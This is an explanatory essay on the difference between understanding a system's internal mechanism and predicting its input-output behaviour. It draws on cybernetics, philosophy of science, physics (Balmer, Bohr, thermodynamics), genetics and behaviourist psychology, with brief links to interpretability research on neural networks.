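# Understanding a system's internals and predicting its input-output behaviour

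## What it means to understand a system and to predict it

People can study a system from outside, by recording what it does under various conditions and looking for generalisations that cover new cases. They can also look inside and work out which parts produce that behaviour and in what order they interact. Psychologists and economists have long argued over which approach their science needs. Researchers now have the same argument about artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted by a training process rather than from instructions written by a person. People who study systems also have two aims, prediction and understanding. Prediction means saying in advance what the system will do. Understanding is harder to define, and some philosophers take it to be nothing more than very good prediction.

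### Black boxes and mechanisms

Much of the vocabulary comes from electrical engineering. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to the Problem of the Black Box. An engineer is given a sealed box with input terminals, where he may apply any voltages or shocks, and output terminals, where he observes what he can. He has to deduce what he can about the contents. Sometimes engineers faced this problem literally, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide without opening it whether it was worth sending back for repair. Ashby saw the same problem when a psychologist studies a rat in a maze and when a child first tries to work a door handle.

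A *black box* is a system that someone studies only through its inputs and outputs, even if its internals are open to inspection. Principia Cybernetica Web, an online reference work on cybernetics, gives the example of a city. Anyone can trace a tank of fuel to the building that burns it, but a person who wants the city's total carbon dioxide emissions does better to ignore the buildings and count the fuel coming in. The *input-output behaviour* of a system is the full relation between its possible inputs, or input histories, and its outputs. Histories matter because many systems respond to the same input differently depending on what came before. The *internals* are the parts, states and connections inside the system.

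Ashby also described how to proceed. The experimenter first settles on a list of inputs and outputs, since any real system has indefinitely many of both, and then keeps a timed record, the protocol. In his example the box has two input settings, α and β, and four output states, f, g, h and j. Seventeen observations give sixteen transitions from one moment to the next. Sorted by input setting and present output, they never conflict, and they fit into a small table of what comes next:

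| Input | from f | from g | from h | from j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | (never observed) | h | f |

Each filled cell is a small *generalising statement*, a claim about what a system does over a range of inputs but not about how it does it. The table is enough to predict the box's next output from its present output and the lever's position. Ashby concluded that everything anyone can learn from a black box, with inputs and outputs fixed, is a re-coding of the protocol. The empty cell, for example, can't be filled, because no entry in the table leads back to g and an experimenter with only these controls can never return the box to g and try β.

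The same recorded state is often followed by different states. In Ashby's example, a 40 cm pendulum released at 30° is at 10° a quarter of a second later and at –24° after another quarter-second. But if it is released from rest at 10°, it moves to 3° in a quarter-second. The angle determines what comes next only when combined with the angular velocity. For this reason, Ashby defined a system as a list of variables rather than a physical object, and he thought that much of research consists of changing the list until the same state is always followed by the same next state. Better prediction may therefore require measuring another variable rather than examining the system's internals.

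A *mechanism* is the organised parts and activities inside a system that together produce a given behaviour. *A General Black Box Theory*, by the physicist and philosopher Mario Bunge (1963), describes systems without reference to their mechanisms. It represents each stimulus and response as a channel between the box and its environment, and treats the response as a functional of the input, meaning a rule that takes the input's whole course over time and returns the response. Bunge worked out the cases of boxes that transmit perfectly, damp or amplify. The theory applies to physical, biological and social systems alike because it leaves out the structure of the box and the nature of the signals, and Bunge called it superficial for the same reason. He built it to show both the powers and the limits of the approach. The overall chemical equation of photosynthesis is a black-box statement in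 his sense, because it gives only what goes in (water and carbon dioxide) and what comes out (sugar and oxygen). A deeper theory describes the process in between. Bunge later called such theories "mechanismic", since a mechanism need not be mechanical.

### One function, two programs

Suppose two programs multiply whole numbers from 0 to 99. The first looks up each product in a table of 10,000 entries. The second starts at zero and adds the first number as many times as the second number requires. Their answers agree on all 10,000 pairs. If only the answers are visible, the programs are behaviourally equivalent, meaning that no input-output test can distinguish them. Each is a different *realisation* of the same behaviour, meaning an internal structure that produces it.

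Timing the two programs distinguishes them. The second program needs eight additions for 7 × 8 and eighty for 7 × 80, but only seven for 80 × 7. The lookup takes about the same time for all three. Whether this counts as a difference in behaviour depends on whether the experimenter listed running time as an output, which is Ashby's point about lists.

The two programs also fail differently when damaged. If the table's entry for 7 × 8 is changed from 56 to 57, the first program gets one of the 10,000 products wrong. If the second program's adder is damaged so that every addition comes out one too high, 7 × 8 gives 64. Every product is wrong unless the second number is zero, which makes 9,900 errors, each equal in size to the second number. Someone who knew only that both programs multiply could not have predicted either pattern.

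Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe this gap as a common motive for *mechanistic interpretability*, the research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Many algorithms can solve the same task, so success at the task does not reveal which one a system uses. But they think it is misleading to treat behaviour and mechanism as rival subjects. Odd results in edge cases and patterns of failure can indicate a particular algorithm, as the lopsided running times above point to repeated addition.

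Prediction and knowledge of the mechanism can also occur separately, and there are everyday examples of all four combinations. We have both for a pendulum. We know that gravity pulls the bob back and momentum carries it past the bottom, and anyone with the equations can compute where it will be a second later from the pendulum's length, angle and velocity. A child who can open a door can predict what pressing the handle will do, but has never seen the mechanism that connects the handle to the latch.

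A roulette wheel is the reverse case. Its parts are visible and obey ordinary mechanics, but players cannot predict the next colour because tiny differences in the throw decide where the ball settles. Ashby noted that the *probability* of red is quite predictable, with a constant value of about a half, so the poor prediction concerns one variable, the next colour, rather than the whole wheel. In his example of rats on experimental diets, experimenters could neither predict nor explain the results before Frederick Gowland Hopkins discovered the importance of vitamins. What they described as the same diet did not always have the same result, and they did not know the factor that would have explained why.

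### Four tests of understanding

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) starts from roughly the question of how much a person must get right before we say they understand a system. It distinguishes predicting the response to unseen inputs from predicting the response to an intervention on the internals, two tests that neural network researchers tend to conflate. An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an input, an internal part or the surroundings, made to see what happens. There are four tests in all, including one easier than these two and one harder.

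1. Predict the outputs for familiar inputs, those like the ones already on record. For a neural network these are *in-distribution* inputs, similar to the data it was trained or tested on. A long enough protocol will do, with no idea of what is inside.
2. Predict the outputs for new kinds of input, which differ systematically from the old ones (*out-of-distribution*). Ask the two programs for 120 × 3. The table has no such cell, while repeated addition, if nothing blocks the larger number, returns 360.
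3. Predict what follows from a change to an internal part, such as the overwritten cell or the faulty adder. In neural networks the usual change is *ablation*, which means disabling or neutralising a component to see how behaviour changes.
4. Predict what an altered version of the system would do: the second program rebuilt to add the larger number the smaller number of times, say, or a network that someone trains again on other data. This calls for knowing which features of the design the behaviour depends on, beyond how one specimen reacts to being disturbed.

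The order is only rough. Li and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training data. Under one, a string is accepted if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the other, the brackets must also nest properly. The string "))((" satisfies only the first rule. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, but on strings of this new kind some followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a small third group went by the first symbol alone. A model's accuracy on familiar strings therefore did not indicate how it would classify the new ones.

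The researchers then looked at attention, the part of a Transformer that determines how strongly each position in the input affects another. Certain attention patterns on familiar strings predicted that a model would apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. Yet ablation showed that some of the components with these patterns worked against the nesting rule. A researcher could therefore pass the second test with an observation that would fail the third if taken as a description of causes. This example shows that passing the second test does not guarantee passing the third, but because it involves tiny models on an artificial task, it is little evidence of how often the results differ.

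### Levels of description

People talk past each other about understanding partly because they want answers at different levels. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982), in *Vision*, distinguished three levels for any machine that processes information. The computational level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level concerns how it represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it takes from one to the other. The hardware level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes, describes his example of a cash register. Its computational level is the theory of addition, which includes rules such as that the order of the items makes no difference. Its algorithmic level is the routine of adding the least significant digits first and carrying when a sum exceeds 9. Its hardware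 level is the wires and transistors.

The two multiplication programs agree at the computational level and differ at the algorithmic one. The level a person needs to understand depends on what they want to predict. The theory of multiplication is enough to predict the answer. Predicting the running time, or the errors that follow damage to the adder, requires knowing the algorithm, and predicting what happens when the machine overheats requires knowing the hardware.

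Marr's earlier version, in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), had four levels, including a separate one for committing an algorithm to particular mechanisms. He called the levels "nearly independent". The problem determines the computation, the available hardware limits the mechanisms, and the choice of algorithm depends on both. Knowledge of one level therefore narrows the options at the next but does not settle them.

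Marr's levels are different descriptions of one machine, but biologists also use "levels" to mean parts within parts. A neuron's firing is a single step in an account of a brain circuit, and it has its own mechanism in the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues argue that both accounts are mechanistic and that neither is more real than the other. They also doubt that a neural network has one true division into parts; the useful division may depend on whether a researcher wants to control outputs or detect deception. Ashby makes the same point with a radio set, which has one diagram of connections for an electrician and another for a mechanic, because an insulator holds two parts firmly together but passes no current between them.

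A complete diagram of a system's modules and connections may not show what each module is for. *Learning human preferences*, a post on an online forum, distinguishes "white-box" knowledge, which covers a program's modules and the arrows between them, from "structured white-box" knowledge, which also covers each module's purpose. If the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" are erased from a diagram of an agent, the arrows alone may not show which label belongs to which module. Ruling out the wrong labelling requires further assumptions, for instance that preferences change more slowly than beliefs.

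### Laws, mechanisms and what is real

Philosophers of science have two main accounts of explanation, which differ on how well a black-box theory can explain. On the law-based account, which Carl Hempel developed as the "covering-law" model, explaining an event means deriving it from a general law and the conditions that held beforehand. In Ashby's table, for example, state h always changes to j when the lever is at α. If the lever was at α and the box was in h, it follows that the box went to j. This derivation is a prediction before the event and an explanation after it. On this account, a black-box theory with reliable laws explains perfectly well.

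However, some derivations predict an event without explaining it. A sharp fall in the barometer regularly precedes a storm but does not cause it. In *Mechanism and Explanation*, Bunge (1997) objected that the covering-law model captures only the logical side of explanation, in which a particular case is subsumed under a general statement. He argued that a proper explanation exhibits a lawful mechanism, "what makes a concrete system tick". Such an explanation still needs laws, but they must include laws about how the system works.

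Machamer, Darden and Craver published an influential version of the mechanistic account in 2000, drawing on neurobiology and molecular biology. They found 597 uses of "mechanism" in the titles and abstracts of *Nature* and its sister journals for 1992–1997, and complained that philosophers still had no adequate analysis of the word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, the sense that took hold was that one explains what a whole does by the organisation and activities of its components. The practical attraction of such an explanation is control, since someone who has found the components responsible for a behaviour has some idea of which one to change.

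Defenders of laws can fairly reply that the gas law seems to explain some things, even though it relates pressure, volume and temperature without reference to molecules. A full account of every chimney would also make the city's emissions harder to understand. Mechanistic explanations have to stop somewhere too. The account of the second multiplication program doesn't explain how the adder adds, so the adder remains a black box. Mechanists can answer that someone could explain the adder as well if needed. The two sides then disagree partly about whether stopping at some level is a convenience or a defect.

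An older dispute about what theories are for underlies the distinction between understanding and prediction. Realists hold that the hidden things in a successful theory, such as quarks, exist and act roughly as the theory describes. Their best-known argument is that the theory's success in prediction would otherwise be a miracle. Instrumentalists hold that science aims to predict what we can observe, and that hidden entities are tools for doing so. They can point to past theories that predicted well but turned out to be false, to the many internal arrangements that would fit the same observations, and to the logician William Craig's theorem on removing theoretical terms without losing observable consequences. In the philosophy of mind, an instrumentalist may use beliefs and desires to predict what a person will do without claiming that the brain contains any such things.

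Examining a system's internals does not quickly settle the disagreement between instrumentalists and realists. An instrumentalist can count a probe's reading of an internal part as one more output, and a change to that part as one more input. Li and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist even though they worked from internals throughout. They treated the attention patterns as signs of the rule, which were good enough if the forecasts came true. Geneticists can similarly link red hair with tolerance of painkillers before anyone has traced the pathway. A realist will still ask what in the network the patterns are a sign of, because without an answer it is hard to say whether they would mean the same thing in a network trained differently.

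## Laws that predict without describing a mechanism

A *phenomenological law* is a compact generalisation, usually an equation that relates measurable quantities and has one or two constants fitted to data. Physicists had such a law for the light that hydrogen emits for 28 years before anyone derived it from a model of the atom, so the case shows fairly clearly what a mechanism adds to a law that already works.

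### Balmer's formula

Hydrogen glows when an electric discharge passes through it, and a prism separates the light into sharp lines, each at its own wavelength. In 1885 Johann Jakob Balmer, a Swiss schoolteacher, published a formula for these wavelengths. In modern units it is

wavelength = 364.5 nm × n²/(n² − 4), with n = 3, 4, 5 and so on.

For n = 3 the fraction is 9/5 and the wavelength is 656.1 nm, which is the red line. For n = 4 the fraction is 16/12, or 4/3, and the wavelength is 486.0 nm, which is the blue-green line. The physicist Anders Ångström had measured these lines at 656.21 and 486.07 nm. With Balmer's own, slightly larger constant of 364.56 nm, the formula matched all four of Ångström's lines to about one part in 40,000.

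Balmer had chosen both the constant and the form of the equation to fit those four lines, so the match alone proves little. The line for n = 7 was a better test, because Balmer did not know of it when he devised the formula, which puts it at about 397.0 nm. He supposed that either the conditions were wrong for producing the line or the formula did not hold generally. A colleague then told him that other observers had already measured it, along with several more in the ultraviolet, some of them in starlight. With the same constant, the formula came within a tenth of one per cent of the measurements for all five additional lines, none of which he had used to choose the constant.

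Nothing in the formula shows where it stops working. Balmer himself pointed out that it had no relation to a "second spectrum" of hydrogen, which has a great many lines. Physicists later traced that spectrum to hydrogen molecules, whereas Balmer's lines come from single atoms, a distinction that no term in the formula represents.

He also guessed at an extension and got it wrong. He proposed replacing the 4 with the square of any other whole number while keeping the same constant. With 9 in place of 4, the first line should be at 833 nm. The infrared series that Friedrich Paschen found in 1908 starts at 1,875 nm. But Balmer's formula can also be turned upside down:

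1/wavelength = R × (1/4 − 1/n²), where R = 4/(364.5 nm).

This is the same equation, and it gives the same wavelengths for every line Balmer had. If 1/9 replaces 1/4, however, the first line is at 1,875 nm. The Swedish physicist Janne Rydberg worked with differences of this form around 1890 on purely empirical grounds, so nobody needed a model of the atom to find the better extension. But Balmer could not have chosen between the two extensions using only the lines he had.

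### What Bohr's mechanism added

Bohr (1913), in *On the Constitution of Atoms and Molecules*, supposed that hydrogen's single electron circles the nucleus only in certain orbits, which he numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. While it stays in one of these orbits it gives off no light, which contradicted the electrodynamics of the day. When it passes to a lower orbit, it emits light whose frequency is the energy it loses divided by Planck's constant, h. Bohr calculated the energy that binds the electron in orbit n as 2π²me⁴/(h²n²), where m and e are the electron's mass and charge. A passage from orbit n to orbit 2 therefore gives

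frequency = (2π²me⁴/h³) × (1/2² − 1/n²).

This is equivalent to Balmer's law, because frequency is the speed of light divided by wavelength. Balmer's 4 is now the square of the final orbit's number, and his fitted constant is a combination of m, e and h, which physicists had measured in other experiments. From their values Bohr calculated 3.1 × 10¹⁵ per second for the factor in front of the bracket, compared with 3.290 × 10¹⁵ from the observed spectrum. He attributed the difference to errors in the measured values.

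That is a discrepancy of about 6%. The mechanism predicted the already known lines much less accurately than the formula did, but it had other advantages. One was that it explained a limit on the law. Experimenters had seen only 12 of Balmer's lines in vacuum tubes, while astronomers had seen 33 in the light of some stars. In Bohr's model, the width of an orbit grows with the square of its number, so an atom in its 33rd state is as wide as the usual gap between molecules in a very thin gas. Atoms that large can exist only in thin gas, and it takes an enormous volume of thin gas to give off enough light to see. According to *The many faces of the Bohr atom* (Kragh, 2013), radio astronomers found such swollen atoms in interstellar space in 1965, in states near number 100, and later in states as high as 350.

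Ionised helium was a harder test. Edward Pickering had found a series of lines in the star ζ Puppis that looked like hydrogen's, with extra lines in between, and Alfred Fowler had produced them in a tube of hydrogen and helium. Astronomers attributed the lines to hydrogen, but Bohr attributed them to helium atoms that had lost one of their two electrons. The remaining electron circles a nucleus with twice the charge of hydrogen's, so the factor in front of the bracket is four times as large as for hydrogen. Every second line then falls on a Balmer line, as in Pickering's series.

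Fowler objected that the measured ratio was 4.0016 rather than 4, and spectroscopists could measure precisely enough to tell the difference. Bohr replied that he had treated the nucleus as stationary. It has a finite mass and moves slightly as the electron circles it, more so in hydrogen because the hydrogen nucleus is lighter. AIP's *The spectrum of He+ as a proving ground for Bohr's model* gives the corrected ratio as 4.00163 and recounts that Fowler accepted the result. Bohr had no free parameter to adjust, because the masses were already known. The same correction implies that a heavier isotope of hydrogen has slightly shifted spectral lines, and Kragh reports that this guided the discovery of deuterium in 1932.

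The 4gravitons blog post *Generalizing a Black Box Theory*, on models in physics and machine learning, describes this kind of reuse as typical of physics. Physicists take parts of a successful model, such as its particles, and work out what else those parts would do. They can't do this with a formula fitted only to hydrogen, because it has no such parts.

But Bohr's mechanism was wrong. It failed for atoms with several electrons, including neutral helium, and physicists had given up his flat rings of electrons by about 1920. Quantum mechanics then replaced the orbits. Balmer's law outlasted Bohr's explanation of it, because quantum mechanics also yields the law as a very good approximation. This counts against preferring mechanisms on the grounds that they go deeper.

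### The theoretician's dilemma and Craig's theorem

If the hidden parts of a theory can turn out not to exist, why do scientists use them? *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (Hempel, 1958) sets out an argument that science can do without them. Theoretical terms refer to things scientists cannot observe, and are used to predict some observations from others. If the terms fail to connect these observations, they are useless. If they succeed, some law must connect the observations directly, so the terms are unnecessary. The psychologist B. F. Skinner used much the same reasoning against inner states.

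Hempel's simplest example shows the appeal of dispensing with theoretical terms. The law "Wood floats on water; iron sinks in it" has exceptions, such as heavy woods and hollow iron balls. A much better law uses specific gravity, which is weight divided by volume: a solid floats if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. This law doesn't need the new term, because "weight divided by volume" can replace it everywhere. Most theoretical terms have no such definition; for example, no short phrase about instrument readings can replace "electron".

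Craig's theorem (1953) shows that, under very mild conditions, a theory always has a replacement with the same observational consequences and no theoretical terms. Once the theory's vocabulary is divided into observational and theoretical terms, a computer can work through every proof from the axioms in order and discard each result that contains a theoretical term. The remaining list is the theory's whole observational content. But it won't serve as a set of axioms, because there may be no way to check whether a given sentence is on it. A sentence that hasn't appeared after a million proofs might still appear later.

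Craig encodes each sentence's place in the list by repeating the sentence that many times. If sentence A comes fifth, the new axiom is "A and A and A and A and A", which is logically equivalent to A. To check whether a candidate is an axiom, one counts the repetitions, generates the list up to that position and compares the sentence there with the repeated one. This check always ends. The new axioms contain no theoretical terms, and they imply every observational consequence of the old theory and nothing else. The lecture notes *Computability theory* present the underlying result.

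Scientists have good reason not to use the replacement. It always has infinitely many axioms, even when a few observational laws would have been enough. Each new axiom repeats one consequence, so the list does not organise anything, and Craig himself said that it brings no real insight. Producing it also requires the original theory, because the computer generates the proofs from that theory's axioms. For example, a physicist in 1913 could have built the Craig version of Bohr's model of the atom only after Bohr had published the model.

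Hempel also considered a shorter alternative from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which replaces each theoretical term with "there is some property such that...". The theory keeps the same observational consequences and still fits in one sentence. But anyone who accepts that sentence still accepts that unobserved things exist, even though the sentence doesn't name them.

Hempel's main reply rejected the dilemma's premise that theories serve only to deduce observations from other observations. Scientists also use theories to make inferences that are likely but not certain, and the Craig version can lose some of these. Hempel imagined a tiny theory of white phosphorus. In it, white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. It also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with that ignition temperature bursts into flame in air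 warmer than 30°C.

No observation in this theory strictly implies another, since a sample might have all five symptoms and still be something else. The theory therefore has no observational consequences beyond truths of logic, and its Craig version is empty. Yet a chemist who finds all five symptoms will conclude that the sample is probably white phosphorus and keep it cool. The chemist's prediction of fire depends on the theoretical term "white phosphorus".

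An opponent can restore the prediction by adding a new observational rule that things with these five symptoms usually catch fire at 30°C. Philosophers argued for years about whether Hempel had shown theoretical terms to be indispensable. I think adding the rule doesn't answer his point, because before anyone has warmed such a sample, the theory is the only reason to believe the rule.

Hempel later became uneasy about the picture of theories behind the paper. Lutz, in *On Hempel on Hempel*, quotes him calling it "misleading" in lectures around 1970, with this paper as his example. The practical part of his argument does not depend on that picture. If "temperature" means the reading of a mercury thermometer, the laws of temperature apply only between mercury's freezing and boiling points. Physicists can use the same laws far beyond that range if they treat the reading as only one sign of temperature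 and add other thermometers.

### Laws that do not depend on the details

Some laws of thermodynamics make reliable predictions about a system without any knowledge of its parts. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that there is a limit to the work any engine can get from heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one. In the later form of this limit, the largest fraction of the heat that can become work is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine working between 500 K and 300 K can therefore turn at most 40% of the heat into work, whether it runs on steam or air. Carnot thought that heat was an indestructible fluid, but the limit still held after physicists abandoned that theory.

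The argument for the limit on an engine's efficiency does not depend on what is in the cylinder. If an engine could exceed the limit, its work could drive an ideal engine in reverse, as a refrigerator, and the pair would move heat from the cold body to the hot one with no other effect. Nobody has ever observed this. Later physicists explained that the molecular details matter so little because, with 10²² molecules, random departures from the average are about one part in 10¹¹. These departures are relatively larger in small systems, such as a grain that uneven collisions can push about, so the limit is likely to be less reliable there.

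Different substances can follow the same law near a phase transition. As a liquid and its vapour heat up in a sealed vessel, their densities approach each other until they are equal at the critical temperature, which is about 44 K for neon and 290 K for xenon. Just below that temperature, the difference in density for both substances is proportional to the distance from the critical temperature raised to a power of about 0.33, so getting eight times closer roughly halves the difference. Certain magnets lose their magnetisation with the same exponent, and physicists call this agreement between different systems *universality*.

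Physicists explain the shared exponent with renormalisation, which Kenneth Wilson developed for this purpose in the early 1970s. The method starts from a model of the individual molecules, replaces each small block of neighbours with one averaged unit, rescales the result so that it resembles the original model, and then repeats these steps. Near the critical point, fluctuations extend over distances much greater than a molecule, so they remain after many rounds. The details that distinguish neon from xenon matter less with each round, and models that started out different converge. The exponent depends only on what is left, mainly the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the quantity that vanishes at the critical point.

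In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), the philosopher Robert Batterman used this case to separate the question of why a particular sample of xenon behaves as it does near its critical point from the question of why so many different materials behave in the same way. A full account of the molecules in the xenon might answer the first question but not the second, because it would not show which of its thousands of details made no difference. Batterman concluded that some explanations work by showing that details are irrelevant.

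Mechanists can fairly reply that renormalisation begins with a model of interacting parts. Researchers need to know something about those parts, such as whether their forces have a short range, to place a material in its universality class. Universality also gives the exponent but not the critical temperature, which depends on the molecules. So it can be possible to predict one output of a system, but not another, without knowing the mechanism.

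### Whether such laws explain anything

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward proposed that a generalisation explains if it continues to hold when someone intervenes on its variables, at least over some range. Such a generalisation can be used to work out what would have happened if things had been different. The correlation between barometer readings and storms fails this test because moving the needle by hand does not bring a storm. The gas law passes because heating gas in a rigid vessel from 300 K to 330 K raises the pressure by 10%, as the law predicts. Woodward does not require a law to hold without exception, so the gas law can explain pressure at ordinary densities even though it fails at high ones.

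Balmer's formula does badly on this test. Its constant is just a number, and n labels the lines without representing anything an experimenter in 1885 could change, so the formula can't be used to work out what would make the lines move. Bohr's version can be used this way. Doubling the charge of the nucleus makes the factor in front four times as large, and doubling its mass, as in deuterium, shifts the red line by about 0.18 nm. Bohr's orbits don't exist, but these answers are correct without them, so his version still does well on Woodward's test. Someone who insists that an explanation must describe the real parts has to say that Bohr had not explained the spectrum, or had explained it only in part.

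For mechanists such as Machamer, Darden and Craver, the gas law describes what needs explaining, and the explanation is that faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. The molecular account also explains why the law fails at high density, a failure that cannot be predicted from the law alone. At high density, molecules take up a noticeable share of the space and attract one another.

Woodward's test seems to me the better account of what counts as an explanation, though the mechanists are right about what it takes to know where an explanation will stop holding. The test is stricter than it looks, because a fitted curve, such as a scaling law that relates a neural network's error to its size, passes only if changing the size causes the predicted change in error.

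### Darwin and Mendel

Biologists have often left a mechanism out on purpose. The philosopher Marco Nathan, in *Black Boxes* (2021), describes this as a method with three stages. The scientist first frames what needs explaining, using a rough placeholder for the pattern of behaviour, and then decides which causes make a difference to that pattern. Last, the scientist decides how much detail to give each cause, and may leave the inner workings of some unspecified.

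Charles Darwin's argument for natural selection required offspring to resemble their parents and also to vary. He admitted in 1859 that the laws of inheritance were unknown, and he treated heredity as a cause without saying how it worked. In 1868 he proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles that collect in the reproductive organs. This mechanism was wrong, but his argument for natural selection did not depend on it.

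Gregor Mendel supposed that each pea plant carries two factors for a trait, one from each parent, and passes on one of them at random, but he did not know what the factors were made of. If round seeds are dominant over wrinkled, then crossing two plants that each have one factor for round and one for wrinkled should give three round seeds for every wrinkled one. Mendel counted 5,474 round and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1.

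Nathan contrasts these two with Skinner, who he thinks failed because he left mental states out of the list of causes, and with Milton Friedman, who isolated economic concepts from psychology. It is useful to distinguish between relying on a cause without examining how it works and denying that it is a cause. But four cases are too few to establish that this difference explains success, particularly as each scientist worked on a different problem.

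Mendel's laws, like Balmer's, had an unstated limit. Mendel found that different traits pass to offspring independently of one another. Early in the twentieth century, geneticists found pairs of traits that tend to be inherited together. The explanation lay in the mechanism of inheritance, since the genes for these traits are near each other on the same chromosome.

Darwin could ignore how heredity worked only if it preserved differences between individuals, and critics pressed him on this in the 1860s. Many of his contemporaries thought that offspring were a blend of their parents. Under random mating, blending would halve the variance in a population every generation, soon leaving natural selection almost no variation to act on. Mendel's factors do preserve differences, since a wrinkled pea can reappear unchanged after a generation in which every seed was round.

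## Explaining behaviour in psychology with and without inner states

Darwin counted heredity as a cause without settling how it worked. Skinner wanted psychologists to go further and do without inner causes, at least until they had good laws of behaviour. Many of his colleagues doubted that anyone could predict even a rat's behaviour without some idea of what the rat knew and wanted.

### Skinner's case against theories

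Skinner (1950), in *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, used "theory" narrowly, for any explanation that appeals to events "taking place somewhere else, at some other level of observation". Explaining a dog's salivation at a bell by changes in its synapses is a theory in this sense, and so is explaining it by expectations or by abstract quantities such as "excitatory potential". Skinner didn't deny that such events might occur, but he objected that appealing to them postpones explaining the behaviour. A psychologist who says that a rat presses a lever because it expects food still has to explain the expectation, which is at least as hard as explaining the pressing, and may not notice that anything is left to explain.

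Skinner proposed to study the rate at which an animal repeats a simple response, such as pecking a key, and to relate that rate to conditions an experimenter can change. His main example was extinction, the decline in responding after rewards stop. According to one theory, every response builds up an inhibiting state, and effortful responses build up more. A pigeon that has been straining to reach a key should therefore stay slow for a while after the key moves closer. Skinner put a pigeon in a jacket that left only its head and neck free and varied its distance from the key. The pecking rate changed at once, whether the key was moved closer or farther away.

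Skinner's own hypothesis was that pigeons peck less when the situation stops resembling the one in which they got food. Nine pigeons that had learned to peck a yellow triangle pecked far less at a red one, and sped up again as soon as the yellow one returned. A long stretch without food also changes the situation, so birds used to long gaps should keep pecking for longer when food stops. Skinner trained pigeons with irregular gaps that averaged five minutes and sometimes exceeded 21. One of them then made more than 6,000 unrewarded pecks with little change in rate. The hypothesis led to this new and rather surprising result without referring to any inner state.

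One of Skinner's pigeons had not seen its training pattern for four years. When the pattern reappeared, the bird pecked the right spot within two seconds. Something in the bird must have lasted those four years, but Skinner's account connects the training to the pecking without describing what lasted. The account is enough to predict the pecking as long as nothing, such as a brain injury, disturbs it.

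### The matching law

Skinner admitted that psychologists were making little use of equations, and warned that an equation with enough arbitrary constants would fit anything. In 1961 his former student Richard Herrnstein published one with no constants at all. Herrnstein's pigeons could peck either of two keys, each of which made food available at irregular intervals. If B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of pecks on the keys, and R₁ and R₂ are the numbers of rewards the bird gets from them, then

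B₁/(B₁ + B₂) = R₁/(R₁ + R₂).

A pigeon that gets 40 rewards an hour from the first key and 20 from the second should therefore make two thirds of its pecks on the first. The schedule does not force this result, because each key holds its reward until the next peck, and a bird that split its pecks equally would still collect nearly all the food.

Later experiments turned up two regular deviations. Animals often respond less sharply to a difference in rewards than the law predicts, which researchers call undermatching. They may also favour one key for some other reason, such as its colour or how hard it is to press. In 1974 William Baum proposed a generalised form with a constant for each deviation:

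B₁/B₂ = b × (R₁/R₂)ˢ.

Here b is the bias and s is the sensitivity, and the original law is the case where both equal 1. With no bias and a sensitivity of 0.8, a fairly typical value, the bird in the example makes 64% of its pecks on the first key instead of 67%. If the rewards are 50 and 10 an hour, the prediction falls from 83% to 78%. Skinner's warning applies to the two constants, so the useful test is whether values fitted to a bird's behaviour under some reward ratios predict its behaviour under others.

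The law also fails to predict some choices. Suppose that one key delivers food for one peck in 20 on average and the other for one in 40. The ratio of rewards is then always twice the ratio of pecks, so the two can match only if the bird pecks one key exclusively. Either key would satisfy the equation, so the law doesn't predict which one the bird will choose. Pigeons settle on the better key, as Herrnstein's later account predicts. In that account, the animal keeps shifting towards whichever option has recently yielded more food per response. The account describes steps in behaviour without referring to the brain.

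### Evidence for inner states

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik reported the best-known challenge to this programme in 1930. They ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points and counted wrong turns. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food and improved only a little. A third group found no food for the first ten days, and over those days it made about as many errors as the second. It found food on the eleventh day, and on the twelfth it made about as few errors as the first group.

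A single meal is unlikely to have taught the rats the maze's 14 turns. Tolman concluded that they had learned the layout during the ten days without food and had no reason to use it until food appeared on the eleventh. He later called what they had learned a cognitive map. Skinner distrusted this distinction between learning and performance, calling it a "refuge from the data". But here it explains the rats' sudden improvement, which a gradual strengthening of rewarded responses does not.

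Behaviourists could reply that the unfed rats improved slightly, so something other than food, perhaps removal from the maze, may have rewarded them. They could also include the rats' history in the law, by stating that rats that have explored a maze run it accurately once it contains food. This predicts the result without mentioning an inner state. But a psychologist would need more such statements for blocked paths, new starting points and so on, whereas a rat with a map should cope with all of them. An inner state is useful here because it summarises many different histories that have the same effect on later behaviour. Psychologists can propose one before making any claim about neurons, though in 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the animal is in a particular place.

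The linguist Noam Chomsky made a different objection in his 1959 review of Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*. In a pigeon's box, "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have exact meanings because the experimenter controls the key and the food. Chomsky argued that they lose these meanings when Skinner applies them to conversation. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting control the response. But the person might have said that it clashed with the wallpaper or hung too low. If the psychologist can identify the controlling property only after hearing the remark, the account predicts nothing. Chomsky added that people constantly produce and understand sentences that are new to them, and that children learn to do so without careful rewards from adults. He thought any explanation had to include what the speaker contributes, such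 as knowledge of a grammar.

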